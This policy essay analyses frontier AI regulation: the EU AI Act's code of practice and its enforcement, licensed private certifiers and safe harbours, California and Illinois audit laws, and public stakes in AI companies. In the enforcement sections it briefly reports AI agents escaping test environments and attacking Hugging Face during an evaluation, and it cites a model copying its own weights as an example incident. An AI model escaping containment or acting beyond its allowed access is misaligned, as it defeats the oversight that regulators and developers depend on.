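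Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. They must evaluate each model, including by deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also secure the model and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

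Article 55 leaves open how much testing is enough and what level of risk is too high, so Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage codes of practice that supply the detail. Companies can rely on a code until formal European technical standards replace it, and the AI Office reviews the code at least every two years, which is much easier than amending the Act. As adopted, the Act also let the Commission write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, so companies that disliked the drafts could not escape detailed rules by letting the process fail.

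### Who wrote the code

The Commission gave the drafting of the code to 13 independent experts, who led four working groups. *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), reports that nearly 1,400 people took part in the first round. The first three drafts failed to satisfy the participants, and the experts missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025. The Commission published the fourth and final version on 10 July. On 1 August the AI Office and the AI Board, on which each member state has a representative, published their assessment that the code was adequate.

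The companies therefore did not write the code, but they had better access than other participants to the people who did. Article 56 lets the AI Office invite model providers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society groups, academics and others may "support the process". The providers had their own workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two organisations that monitor lobbying, argued in April 2025 that this was privileged access, because most other participants could only attend large plenary meetings and submit written comments.

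When the Commission set up the process, it justified the workshops by saying that providers were the main addressees of the code and that everyone in the plenary would be able to read the minutes. The chairs also invited written comments from working-group participants and plenary observers, as in their opening statement to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published by Digital Watch. These measures are a good answer to a charge of secrecy but a weaker one to a charge of unequal influence, since someone who reads the minutes afterwards has missed the chance to object in the meeting.

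It is hard to tell how much the access changed the text. The third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks every developer must assess to a list of risks to consider, over the objections of rights groups. However, Marcelin and Apraxine report that some technology companies criticised the final code for going beyond the Act. These complaints do not prove that the drafters were independent, because companies have a reason to complain about any rule they want loosened further.

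### What the safety and security chapter requires

The code has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers and correspond to Article 53. The chapter on safety and security applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models and corresponds to Article 55.

A developer that signs this chapter must write a safety framework that describes how it will identify and measure risks and decide whether they are acceptable. The developer must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, it defines tiers, usually based on what the model can do, and the safeguards each tier requires.

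The chapter then limits what the developer may do in light of the results. The developer should proceed with development, release or use only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back. The Accord has no such clause. However, the developer decides which risks are acceptable, so a company with a high tolerance for risk could follow the procedure fully and still release a dangerous model.

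Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model too, unless, for example, it is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified. The developer sets out its tests, results and reasoning in a model report, which it must give to the AI Office by the time it releases the model. The code does not require the AI Office to approve the report before release.

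After release, the developer must monitor the model and report serious incidents by fixed deadlines. A first report is due within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a model copying its own weights to another computer, and ten days for a death. However, the law firm Latham & Watkins, in *EU AI Act*, found that the code left the criteria for reporting serious incidents open. The deadlines do little if a company can decide that an event was not serious enough to report.

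### What a signature changes

A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission promises to focus enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the code. It also takes their commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. Signatories also gain a seat on the Signatory Taskforce, which the Commission describes in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The AI Office chairs this group, which discusses how to apply the code consistently, so signatories have a regular channel to their regulator that other companies lack.

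The code is not a safe harbour, though. A company that meets formal European standards is legally presumed to comply under Article 53, but the article creates no such presumption for a company that follows a code. Under the code's own terms, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory may withdraw at any time, but it would still owe every duty in the Act.

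A company that doesn't sign must show by "alternative adequate means" that it complies. The Commission expects it to explain its measures, for instance in a gap analysis that compares them with the code's, and warns that the company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. Companies that rejected the code therefore still have to justify their own approach by comparison with it.

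The six companies behind the Accord made different choices in Europe. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, as did Amazon, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must prove in some other way that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. It complained that the copyright rules were an overreach. Meta refused to sign any of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Nvidia and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the Commission's list of signatories.

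Companies were not entirely free to choose whether to sign, because the advantages of signing put pressure on them. According to Bertuzzi, the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. But Meta can still sell its models in the EU without signing, and its duties there come from a law that the EU's legislature passed.

### Breaking the code and breaking the Accord

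Suppose a company that has signed both documents releases a frontier model without the outside evaluation that it promised.

Under the code, the AI Office should be able to see the omission in the model report. According to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, employees can also report concerns through a confidential whistleblower tool, and the AI Office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Under the Accord, the auditor's findings go to the company's board, so outsiders may never learn of the omission.

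The next step is to get the documents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to require them from any provider and to fine one that refuses or gives misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. Under Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, it can demand as much access as the developer's employees have, including to source code and model weights. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the testers. When it appoints an expert, it must consider whether that person has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. The Accord gives nobody a right to documents, although the FTC could demand some in a consumer-protection case.

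Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission cannot fine a company merely for breaking the code. It would have to find that the company had intentionally or negligently infringed the Act, failed to answer a request properly, refused access to a model or ignored a measure that the Commission had requested. The company in the example could therefore argue that its internal tests were good enough for Article 55, which requires evaluation but does not mention outside testers. That argument might be difficult to win, because the Commission seems to be adopting the code's reading of the law. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has described the use of outside experts to test very capable models as an obligation under the Act itself, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

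If the Commission won, it could fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. Breaking the Accord carries no fine, and a first FTC case rarely leads to one.

The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market as an interim measure, on preliminary evidence of an infringement. These powers apply only to the EU market, so the developer could keep selling the model in the United States. Before the Commission issues a fine, the company can see the evidence against it and has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The American export-control order against Fable 5 came with far fewer of these safeguards.

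### Enforcement since August 2026

So far the Commission has mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. Some accounts give 29 August, but Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported the requests on 26 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests. The first went to developers of some of the most advanced models and concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the AI Office.

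On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, mentioned recalls and said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", as quoted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' escapes from test environments. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined any developer or ordered any model off the market under these rules.

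Incident reporting has worked only partly. Both companies told the Commission about their July incidents before the public knew, officials said in a report carried by Euronext. But Virkkunen told reporters in November that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, which limits what a duty to report can reveal.

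Some lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, arguing that it applies only to models already on the market, and several of the escapes happened during testing. A Commission official answered, in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, that the rules do not apply during the test phase but begin to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Article 55 partly supports the Commission, because it covers risks that stem from a model's "development". But it binds "providers", and a company that uses a powerful model internally and never sells it may not count as its provider. The courts have not yet decided the question, which matters a great deal if the most dangerous models are ones that no customer has used.

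The EU's capacity to check compliance is another limit. The AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Uuk describes an open letter, backed by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and several civil society groups, which warned that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies report about themselves. It urged the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The Commission has begun to do some of this and is preparing secure environments for testing advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). For models released before August 2025, enforcement starts only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

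## How would private regulators licensed by the state work?

In a regulatory market, private bodies do most of the work of checking developers, which the EU's AI Office has to do with its own small staff. The government sets a goal, such as a very low risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, and licenses several private regulators to work out how to meet it. Each developer must choose one of these regulators, pay it and follow its rules. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed this for AI in *Regulatory Markets* (2023).

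Developers can switch regulators, so the regulators compete on price and method. One regulator might test models with automated tools that a public agency would take years to buy. The government no longer needs to understand every detail of the technology, but it has to judge whether each private regulator does its job well.

Hadfield and Freedman make a more recent case for the idea in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*. They argue that governments lack the companies' technical knowledge, while companies lack the public's authority to decide which risks are acceptable. Under their scheme, the government would settle the values, and independent verification organisations (IVOs) would design and run the tests. The government could revoke an IVO's licence if its plan proved misleading, it lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, which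 has hoped to become a licensed verifier itself, so he has an interest in the outcome.

### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Hadfield and Clark would require developers to choose a regulator. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would make participation voluntary and offer developers protection from lawsuits if they joined. Ball, a fellow at Fathom and two other institutions when he wrote the paper, credits Hadfield and Clark as a main inspiration.

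Under his plan, a legislature creates a commission of officials and outside experts. The commission licenses private bodies that have the necessary technical and legal skills and are independent of the AI industry. Each body publishes its own safety and security standards, certifies developers that meet them and audits those developers once a year. The commission periodically audits the private bodies and decides whether to renew their licences.

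Several people could take something away when things go wrong:

- The private body can withdraw a developer's legal protection if the developer doesn't comply with its standards.
- The commission can revoke a private body's licence for negligence or misconduct, for example if the body ignored a developer's violations. Every developer that the body certified then loses its protection.
- A developer has no protection for conduct that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. In practice, a court would probably decide this after a victim sued.

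The commission can investigate a developer, but the plan gives it no way to withdraw a single developer's certificate. If a private body refuses to act against a dangerous client, the commission has to revoke the body's licence, which also ends protection for all its other clients. Ball calls this a blunt instrument and wants it that way, because developers will then avoid a body they know to be lax. In his example, Companies A and B both sign up with a lenient Regulator C. If B's model causes a major harm, the commission can revoke C's licence, and A loses its protection as well.

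Ball gives the government a smaller role than Hadfield and Freedman do. His commission would have no broad power to make rules and would judge applicants mainly on their technical ability. He suggests that lawmakers could set measurable targets, such as a maximum number of incidents, once they had enough data. Until then, the private bodies would decide how safe a model has to be, which is the kind of value judgement that Hadfield and Freedman reserve for the public.

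He also acknowledges that keeping the bodies independent will be difficult, since many of the people qualified to work for them will come from AI companies and may own shares in those companies. His remedies include making staff sell those shares, keeping recent industry employees off the boards and capping the proportion of staff with industry experience.

### What a safe harbour does in court

Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer under tort law, which lets people recover compensation for wrongful injury. In a typical negligence case, the hospital would have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage.

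A full safe harbour ends the hospital's case once the developer shows that it had a valid certificate, unless the hospital can prove something worse than ordinary carelessness. Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes that a certified developer was careful, but the hospital can still win by proving otherwise. According to Hadfield and Freedman, a bill in Ohio takes this approach. The weakest version only lets the court consider the certificate along with the other evidence.

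Ball prefers a full safe harbour but would accept a presumption, or a limit that removed full protection in the largest disasters, such as those causing over $500 million in damage. His safe harbour covers only tort claims over misuse by other people. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply, and so would tort law when a developer's own use of a model causes harm. The safe harbour would therefore not have protected OpenAI from tort claims over its agents' attack on Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026.

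Ball's main argument for the protection is that AI is a platform technology, like electricity or the telephone network. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and Ball thinks it would be similarly unreasonable to hold a developer responsible for everything its customers do with AI. He also argues that without the protection, judges and juries who lack technical expertise would set the first AI safety standards by deciding unusual cases one at a time.

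The comparison with telephones is weaker than it looks, because a phone company can't easily tell a fraudulent call from an honest one, while a frontier developer can train its model to refuse certain requests and can often monitor what customers ask for. Ball himself lists both among the tasks governance should encourage. If a developer can prevent some misuse at a reasonable cost, the threat of lawsuits gives it a reason to do so.

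### What California and Illinois enacted

California's SB 813 was originally close to Ball's plan. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes the March 2025 version, under which the attorney general would have designated private certifiers for three years at a time. A developer sued over personal injury or property damage could have defended itself by showing that its model was certified when the injury happened. This protection was broader than Ball's. It applied whether or not anyone had misused the model, and its only exception was intentional misconduct, so even a grossly negligent developer could have used it.

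The attorney general could have revoked a certifier's designation on any of five grounds:

- its plan was materially misleading or inaccurate
- it systematically failed to follow the plan
- it had lost its independence from the AI industry
- new technology had made its methods obsolete
- a model or application that it certified had caused significant harm.

In a sceptical analysis, the committee warned that immunity discourages care and leaves injured people to bear their own losses. It also noted that applicants would audit their own independence and that the attorney general couldn't change their plans. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, told the committee that it was one of a handful of organisations qualified to become a certifier. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which usually disagree about lawsuits, both opposed the bill.

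Legislators then rewrote the bill several times. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a January version with a state commission on AI standards and safety. According to a later analysis for the California State Assembly, the commission would write two sets of standards, one for meeting California's legal requirements and an advanced one for developers that do substantially more.

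Governor Newsom signed a much thinner law on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no commission and no safe harbour. It gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. Developers don't have to hire an IVO. An IVO can charge a market rate to the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. In a lawsuit, an audit that follows the agency's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This provision adds little protection, because a developer's lawyers would probably have put such an audit in evidence anyway.

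The agency must consider conflicts of interest, misleading statements, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity when it decides whether to suspend an IVO. The list no longer includes obsolete methods or serious harm from a model that the IVO approved. An IVO could therefore miss a dangerous flaw and keep its designation, unless the agency found that the mistake cast doubt on the IVO's competence or broke a professional standard.

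Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, at the same time, which sets rules for anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only auditors on a public register may do this work from 1 January 2029. An auditor can't check a system that it helped to build, and it can't assign staff who had worked on the matter for the developer in the previous 12 months. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with a developer for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted version bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could apply to the developer right after finishing a favourable report.

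Registration doesn't prove that an auditor is good, since auditors mainly supply information about themselves and the state says it doesn't endorse them. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, but it must first explain why and give the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, report that Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require large frontier developers to have independent annual audits. It applies to developers with revenues above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law itself, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires the audits from 2028. The developer picks and pays its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend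 on the findings.

The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. This makes the Illinois audit more open than the one in the Accord, where the report goes to the company's board. But the law mostly requires a developer to write a safety framework and follow it, so the auditor largely checks the company against a framework the company wrote itself.

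Skipping the audit can cost a company up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the attorney general can sue over a violation, but the law doesn't change victims' other legal rights.

| Part of the earlier proposals | California (SB 813 and AB 1405) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|
| The government approves the private bodies | Yes, by designating IVOs and registering auditors | No |
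| Developers must use a private body | No | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| The private body writes the safety standards | IVOs propose their own methods, which bind no developer | No |
| Approval protects a developer from lawsuits | No; a court may consider the audit | No |
| Developers suffer if their private body loses its approval | They have no legal protection to lose | There is no state approval to lose |

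Illinois will require developers to hire auditors with "demonstrated competence", but nobody will approve the auditors. California will approve verifiers, though hiring one will be optional. The two laws could end up working together, because a Californian designation would be an easy way for an auditor to show competence in Illinois.

### A developer chooses a certifier

Ball's plan depends on how developers choose between strict and lenient certifiers. The following example uses invented numbers to show how they might choose.

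A hypothetical developer faces a 2% chance each year that someone will misuse its model and cause $1 billion in damage, and a court would make the developer pay all of it. A safety programme that costs $12 million a year would cut the chance to 0.5%. Two licensed certifiers, one strict and one lenient, each charge $2 million a year. Only the strict one requires the safety programme, but either certificate gives the developer a full safe harbour.

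| Invented example, $ million a year | Safety programme | Certifier's fee | Expected damages the developer pays | Developer's total | Expected harm that victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate, no programme | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| No certificate, with programme | 12 | 0 | 5 | 17 | 0 |
| Strict certifier | 12 | 2 | 0 | 14 | 5 |
| Lenient certifier | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 20 |

Without any certifiers, the developer would run the safety programme, because spending $12 million saves it $15 million in expected damages. If the strict certifier were the only one, the developer would sign up with it and keep the programme. When the lenient certifier enters the market, the developer switches to it, drops the programme and saves $12 million a year. The chance of a disaster is then four times what it was under ordinary lawsuits.

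Competition lowers standards here because the strict and lenient certificates bring the same legal benefit. If banks bought only from strictly certified developers, and sales to banks earned the developer more than $12 million a year in profit, it would choose the strict certifier without government pressure. Hadfield and Freedman hope that insurers and large customers will have this effect, but they can do so only if they can tell a strict certifier from a lenient one.

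A certifier can be cheap because it is efficient rather than lax. One might find a way to cut the annual risk of disaster to 0.5% for $6 million instead of $12 million, and everyone would gain if developers moved to it. Supporters of regulatory markets hope for this kind of innovation. But the government has to be able to tell the efficient certifier from the lax one, and accident records won't help much, because a developer would probably go ten years without a disaster under either. The chance is about 82% at a 2% annual risk and about 95% at 0.5%.

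So the government has to inspect the certifiers. Suppose that losing its protection would cost the developer $40 million in delayed contracts, legal exposure and a hurried search for a new certifier. The lenient certifier saves it $12 million a year. The developer will choose the strict one if

*yearly chance that the lenient certifier loses its licence × cost to the developer > yearly saving*

With these numbers, the chance must be above 30%, since 30% of $40 million is $12 million. If inspectors notice lax work only half the time, they would need to inspect more than 60% of certifiers each year. Raising the cost of revocation to $120 million would lower the required chance to 10%. If revocation cost the developer less than $12 million, no amount of inspection would be enough.

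The three-year terms in the early version of SB 813 would barely have passed this test. One thorough review every three years gives at most a 33% chance per year of catching a lax certifier, and a certifier that knew the date could prepare for it.

Revoking the certifier's licence only after an accident works even less well. If five developers use the lenient certifier, each with an independent 2% risk of disaster a year, there is roughly a 10% chance each year that at least one of them has a disaster. Even if the commission always revoked the licence afterwards, each developer would expect to lose only about $4 million a year, far less than the $12 million it saves. Ball's collective penalty makes the lenient certifier less attractive, but in this example it isn't enough without regular inspections.

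The result would change if revocation also removed protection for harm that had already happened. A developer with the lenient certifier would then expect to pay the full $20 million in damages plus the fee, and the strict certifier would be cheaper at $14 million. Ball's outline doesn't settle this point. The early version of SB 813 would have protected a developer whose certificate was valid at the time of the injury, even if the certifier's license was later revoked. A drawback of retroactive revocation is that a developer that had chosen its certifier in good faith could lose its protection because of mistakes it knew nothing about.

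The example also shows why dropping the safe harbour changed SB 813 so much. Under the enacted law, a lenient IVO can't free the developer from expected damages, so the developer has little reason to look for one. It also has little reason to hire a strict one, which would raise what it pays each year from $17 million with its safety programme alone to $19 million, unless the audit wins it customers or cheaper insurance. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework", and few developers may choose to take part.

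Everything so far assumes that courts make developers pay for all the damage they cause. If victims won only half the time and there were no lenient certifier, the developer's cheapest choice would be to have no certificate and no safety programme, at an expected $10 million a year, compared with $14 million under the strict certifier. A safe harbour attracts developers to strict certification only when they are seriously worried about being sued. It isn't yet clear how worried they should be, because courts have decided few cases about the misuse of frontier models.

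### Lessons from stockbrokers and nuclear plants

Supporters of private regulation often point to FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. It writes rules, examines and fines firms, and can ban individuals from the industry. Almost every firm that deals in securities with the public has to join, and there is no rival association with easier rules.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees FINRA, approves most of its rules before they take effect, hears appeals against its penalties and can punish it for failing to do its job. The SEC used this last power in 1996 against FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers. Two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, had published evidence in 1994 suggesting that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market were tacitly colluding to keep their profit margins high. After investigating,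 the SEC censured the association for failing to police its members properly, and the association had to spend an extra $100 million over five years on enforcement.

Christie and Schultz could make their discovery because they had price data. Outsiders have no similar record of what happens inside an AI company, so they would find it much harder to catch a certifier that ignored violations.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) works differently. American power companies founded it in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and every company that runs a commercial reactor belongs to it. Teams that include engineers from other companies inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO keeps the grades from the public but tells chief executives how their plants compare with the others, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance costs.

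INPO has no power to close a plant and needs no government licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, also inspects plants and can shut a reactor down. It did so at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without getting the problems fixed. After the shutdown, INPO pressed harder, and the company replaced its top executives. INPO's pressure seems to have worked much better once the plant was closed and losing money.

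Joseph Rees called his history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) because the companies believed that one more serious accident anywhere could end the whole industry. Federal law also requires the owners of all the other reactors to contribute, up to well over $100 million per reactor, if an accident costs more than a plant's own insurance covers.

AI developers are less exposed to each other's accidents than nuclear operators are. A disaster caused by one company's model could bring strict laws for all of them, and the attack on Hugging Face increased the pressure on the whole industry. But when INPO began, most power companies were regional monopolies, so they could share safety lessons without helping a competitor. AI companies compete for the same customers, and an accident at one may send business to the others. They also don't have to pay for each other's accidents. Ball's collective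 penalty would create some of this shared exposure, though only among developers that used the same certifier.

FINRA and INPO are each the only private regulator in their field, so a company that dislikes their standards can't switch to a more lenient one. Ball deliberately gives up this safeguard by proposing several competing bodies. He expects a single regulator to become slower and more expensive over time, and he thinks different kinds of models, such as open and closed ones, may need different rules. Competition could be reasonable while nobody knows the best way to test a frontier model, but the precedents offer no evidence that competing regulators would stay strict. The companies' own Standards Authority for Frontier AI could become the dominant body, but with no public regulator above it.

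Hadfield and Freedman say that every lasting example of private regulation has a government behind it. One of their examples, ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses, is out of date because the US government ended its oversight contract in 2016 and ICANN has continued without it. But companies follow ICANN because they all want the internet to work, whereas a safety regulator has to make companies spend money or delay products when they would rather not. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission are better examples of that kind of regulation.

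The EU's AI Office comes closest to being such a regulator for AI. The United States has nothing comparable, since CAISI can't block a release. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of the auditor register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). That may be enough to maintain a list and investigate complaints, but repeating a certifier's tests on a frontier model would take far more money and expertise.

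A government also needs to be able to take over the private body's work if it revokes the licence. Until 1983 the SEC directly supervised brokers who had chosen not to join the private association, so it had some experience of the work. No American agency could take over from an AI certifier today. If a commission closed the body that certified OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, their models would stay on the market with nobody checking them. Both the commission and the certifier would know this in advance, which would make the threat of revocation less credible.

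## What would a body owned or run jointly by companies and government look like?

Lehane's public-private hybrid could be a body that companies and government own or run together. Proposals of this kind range from the 5% government stake in OpenAI to Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for the public to own half of every large American AI company. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States, its allies and leading AI companies build frontier models together.

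### Votes, money and information

Suppose Congress creates a joint body with nine directors to approve training runs and releases. The government appoints four, the companies appoint four, and those eight choose the ninth.

If five votes are enough, the ninth director settles every dispute between the two sides. If the rules require six, either side can block the other, because one side's four directors and the ninth make only five. The government's four directors can then keep a model off the market if its release needs the board's approval, but if a release goes ahead unless the board objects, the companies' four directors can let it through.

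It also matters who picks the directors. Under Sanders's bill, the president would nominate a seven-member commission from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm the members. This would make it harder for a president to fill the commission with loyalists, but a president who could dismiss members at will would regain much of that control. Company seats raise a different problem if only today's leading developers have them, because those developers can then vote on whether a new competitor may release its model.

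Belfield considers three ways for states to vote in an international project: unanimity, one vote per state, or votes weighted by financial contribution, as at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Weighted voting can give one member an effective veto. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes at the IMF, and the most important decisions need 85%, so it can block them alone.

Contributions can buy access as well as votes. In the programme that developed the F-35 fighter jet, countries that paid more received more of the technology and got the aircraft sooner. The source of funding also affects the independence of a body that supervises AI companies. Companies could underfund it if it relied on their fees, as could Congress if it relied on yearly appropriations.

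To judge a training run, the body would need to know when it starts, how long it will last, how much computing power it uses and what data goes into it. Belfield expects the members of a joint project to share this information, which would make it harder to hide a run. The same information is valuable to investors, and an official could know that a model has just failed its safety tests when other shareholders don't. In November 2026 Trump said he would have "loved" to take a stake in Nvidia but worried about legal problems such as insider trading, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

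A legal right to stop a training run is useful only if the company asks for approval before starting. Belfield describes a technical safeguard, multiparty control, in which each party has a cryptographic key and the chips start a job only after every party has approved it. But this needs chip features that are still at the research stage, and it controls only training. Once a model exists, its owner can run it on other chips, so the body would need a separate power over releases and use inside the company.

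Finally, the body has to report to someone, and Belfield wants oversight by Congress and the courts. Members of Congress would need access to classified test results, since they could hardly question a decision to release a model without seeing what the testers found.

### What a shareholding lets the state do

A small stake gives the state a share of the gains and very little power. In August 2025 the US government paid $8.9 billion for 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel. It took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. According to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*, it can buy another 5% if Intel gives up majority control of its chip factories. The deal therefore protects the public interest in Intel keeping control of those factories, without giving officials a say in daily business.

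The holding has done well as an investment, though its value fluctuates a lot. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that it rose to as much as $61 billion before falling to roughly $41 billion in the autumn of 2026.

When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel, the US government obtained a veto share, often called a golden share. The share pays the public nothing, but it lets the government refuse certain decisions, such as plant closures. In September 2025 US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after officials reportedly threatened to use the veto.

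A golden share in an AI company could give the state a veto over large training runs, internal use of a new model, public release and the transfer of model weights. The company would still decide everything else. The state couldn't use the share to order the company to do something, such as hire more safety researchers, except by threatening to block something else. The Illinois case concerned jobs, and a president with a veto over AI releases could likewise use it for purposes unrelated to safety.

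A majority stake normally lets the state elect the board, and through it replace the executives and change the safety policy. Officials know how this differs from a minority stake. The Commerce Department asked the battery company Pure Lithium for 51% in July 2026 and rejected the company's offer of 9.9%, according to a Reuters report discussed in Cato Institute's *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick’s Federal Takeover Attempt*.

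At AI companies, voting power often isn't proportional to share ownership. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation appoints all the company's directors, although it held only about a quarter of the shares at the time. The state could buy most of OpenAI's ordinary shares and still be unable to choose its board. A law meant to give the state control would also have to change the company's voting rules.

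| Form of public holding | Does the public share in the gains? | Can the state block a decision alone? | Can the state give orders alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small stake, as in Intel | Yes | No | No |
| Golden share, as in US Steel | No | Yes, if the decision is on the list | No |
| Half the shares and half the board | Yes | Usually | No |
| Majority with full voting rights | Yes | Yes | Yes, within company law |
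| Full nationalisation | Yes, and it bears the losses | Yes | Yes |

### The OpenAI stake and the Sanders bill

*OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) describes a Financial Times report of July 2026 about early talks between OpenAI and the government. Altman and his colleagues suggested that each leading American AI company put 5% of its shares into something like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil income and pays residents a yearly dividend. A similar AI fund would give Americans money but no vote on what OpenAI releases, just as Alaskans who receive the dividend have no vote on where oil companies drill.

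The amounts per person are smaller than they sound. In November investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). At that valuation, a 5% stake would be worth about $62.5 billion, enough for a one-time payment of roughly $180 to each American. If the fund instead kept the shares and paid out 5% of their value every year, each person would get about $9 a year from OpenAI's contribution.

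The plan doesn't appear to have led to a deal by early December. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* reports that it would probably need an act of Congress. White House officials disagreed about where any shares should go, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred investment accounts for children, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration as of July, according to a source cited in CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. When TIME asked whether the government would invest in OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump answered "I might".

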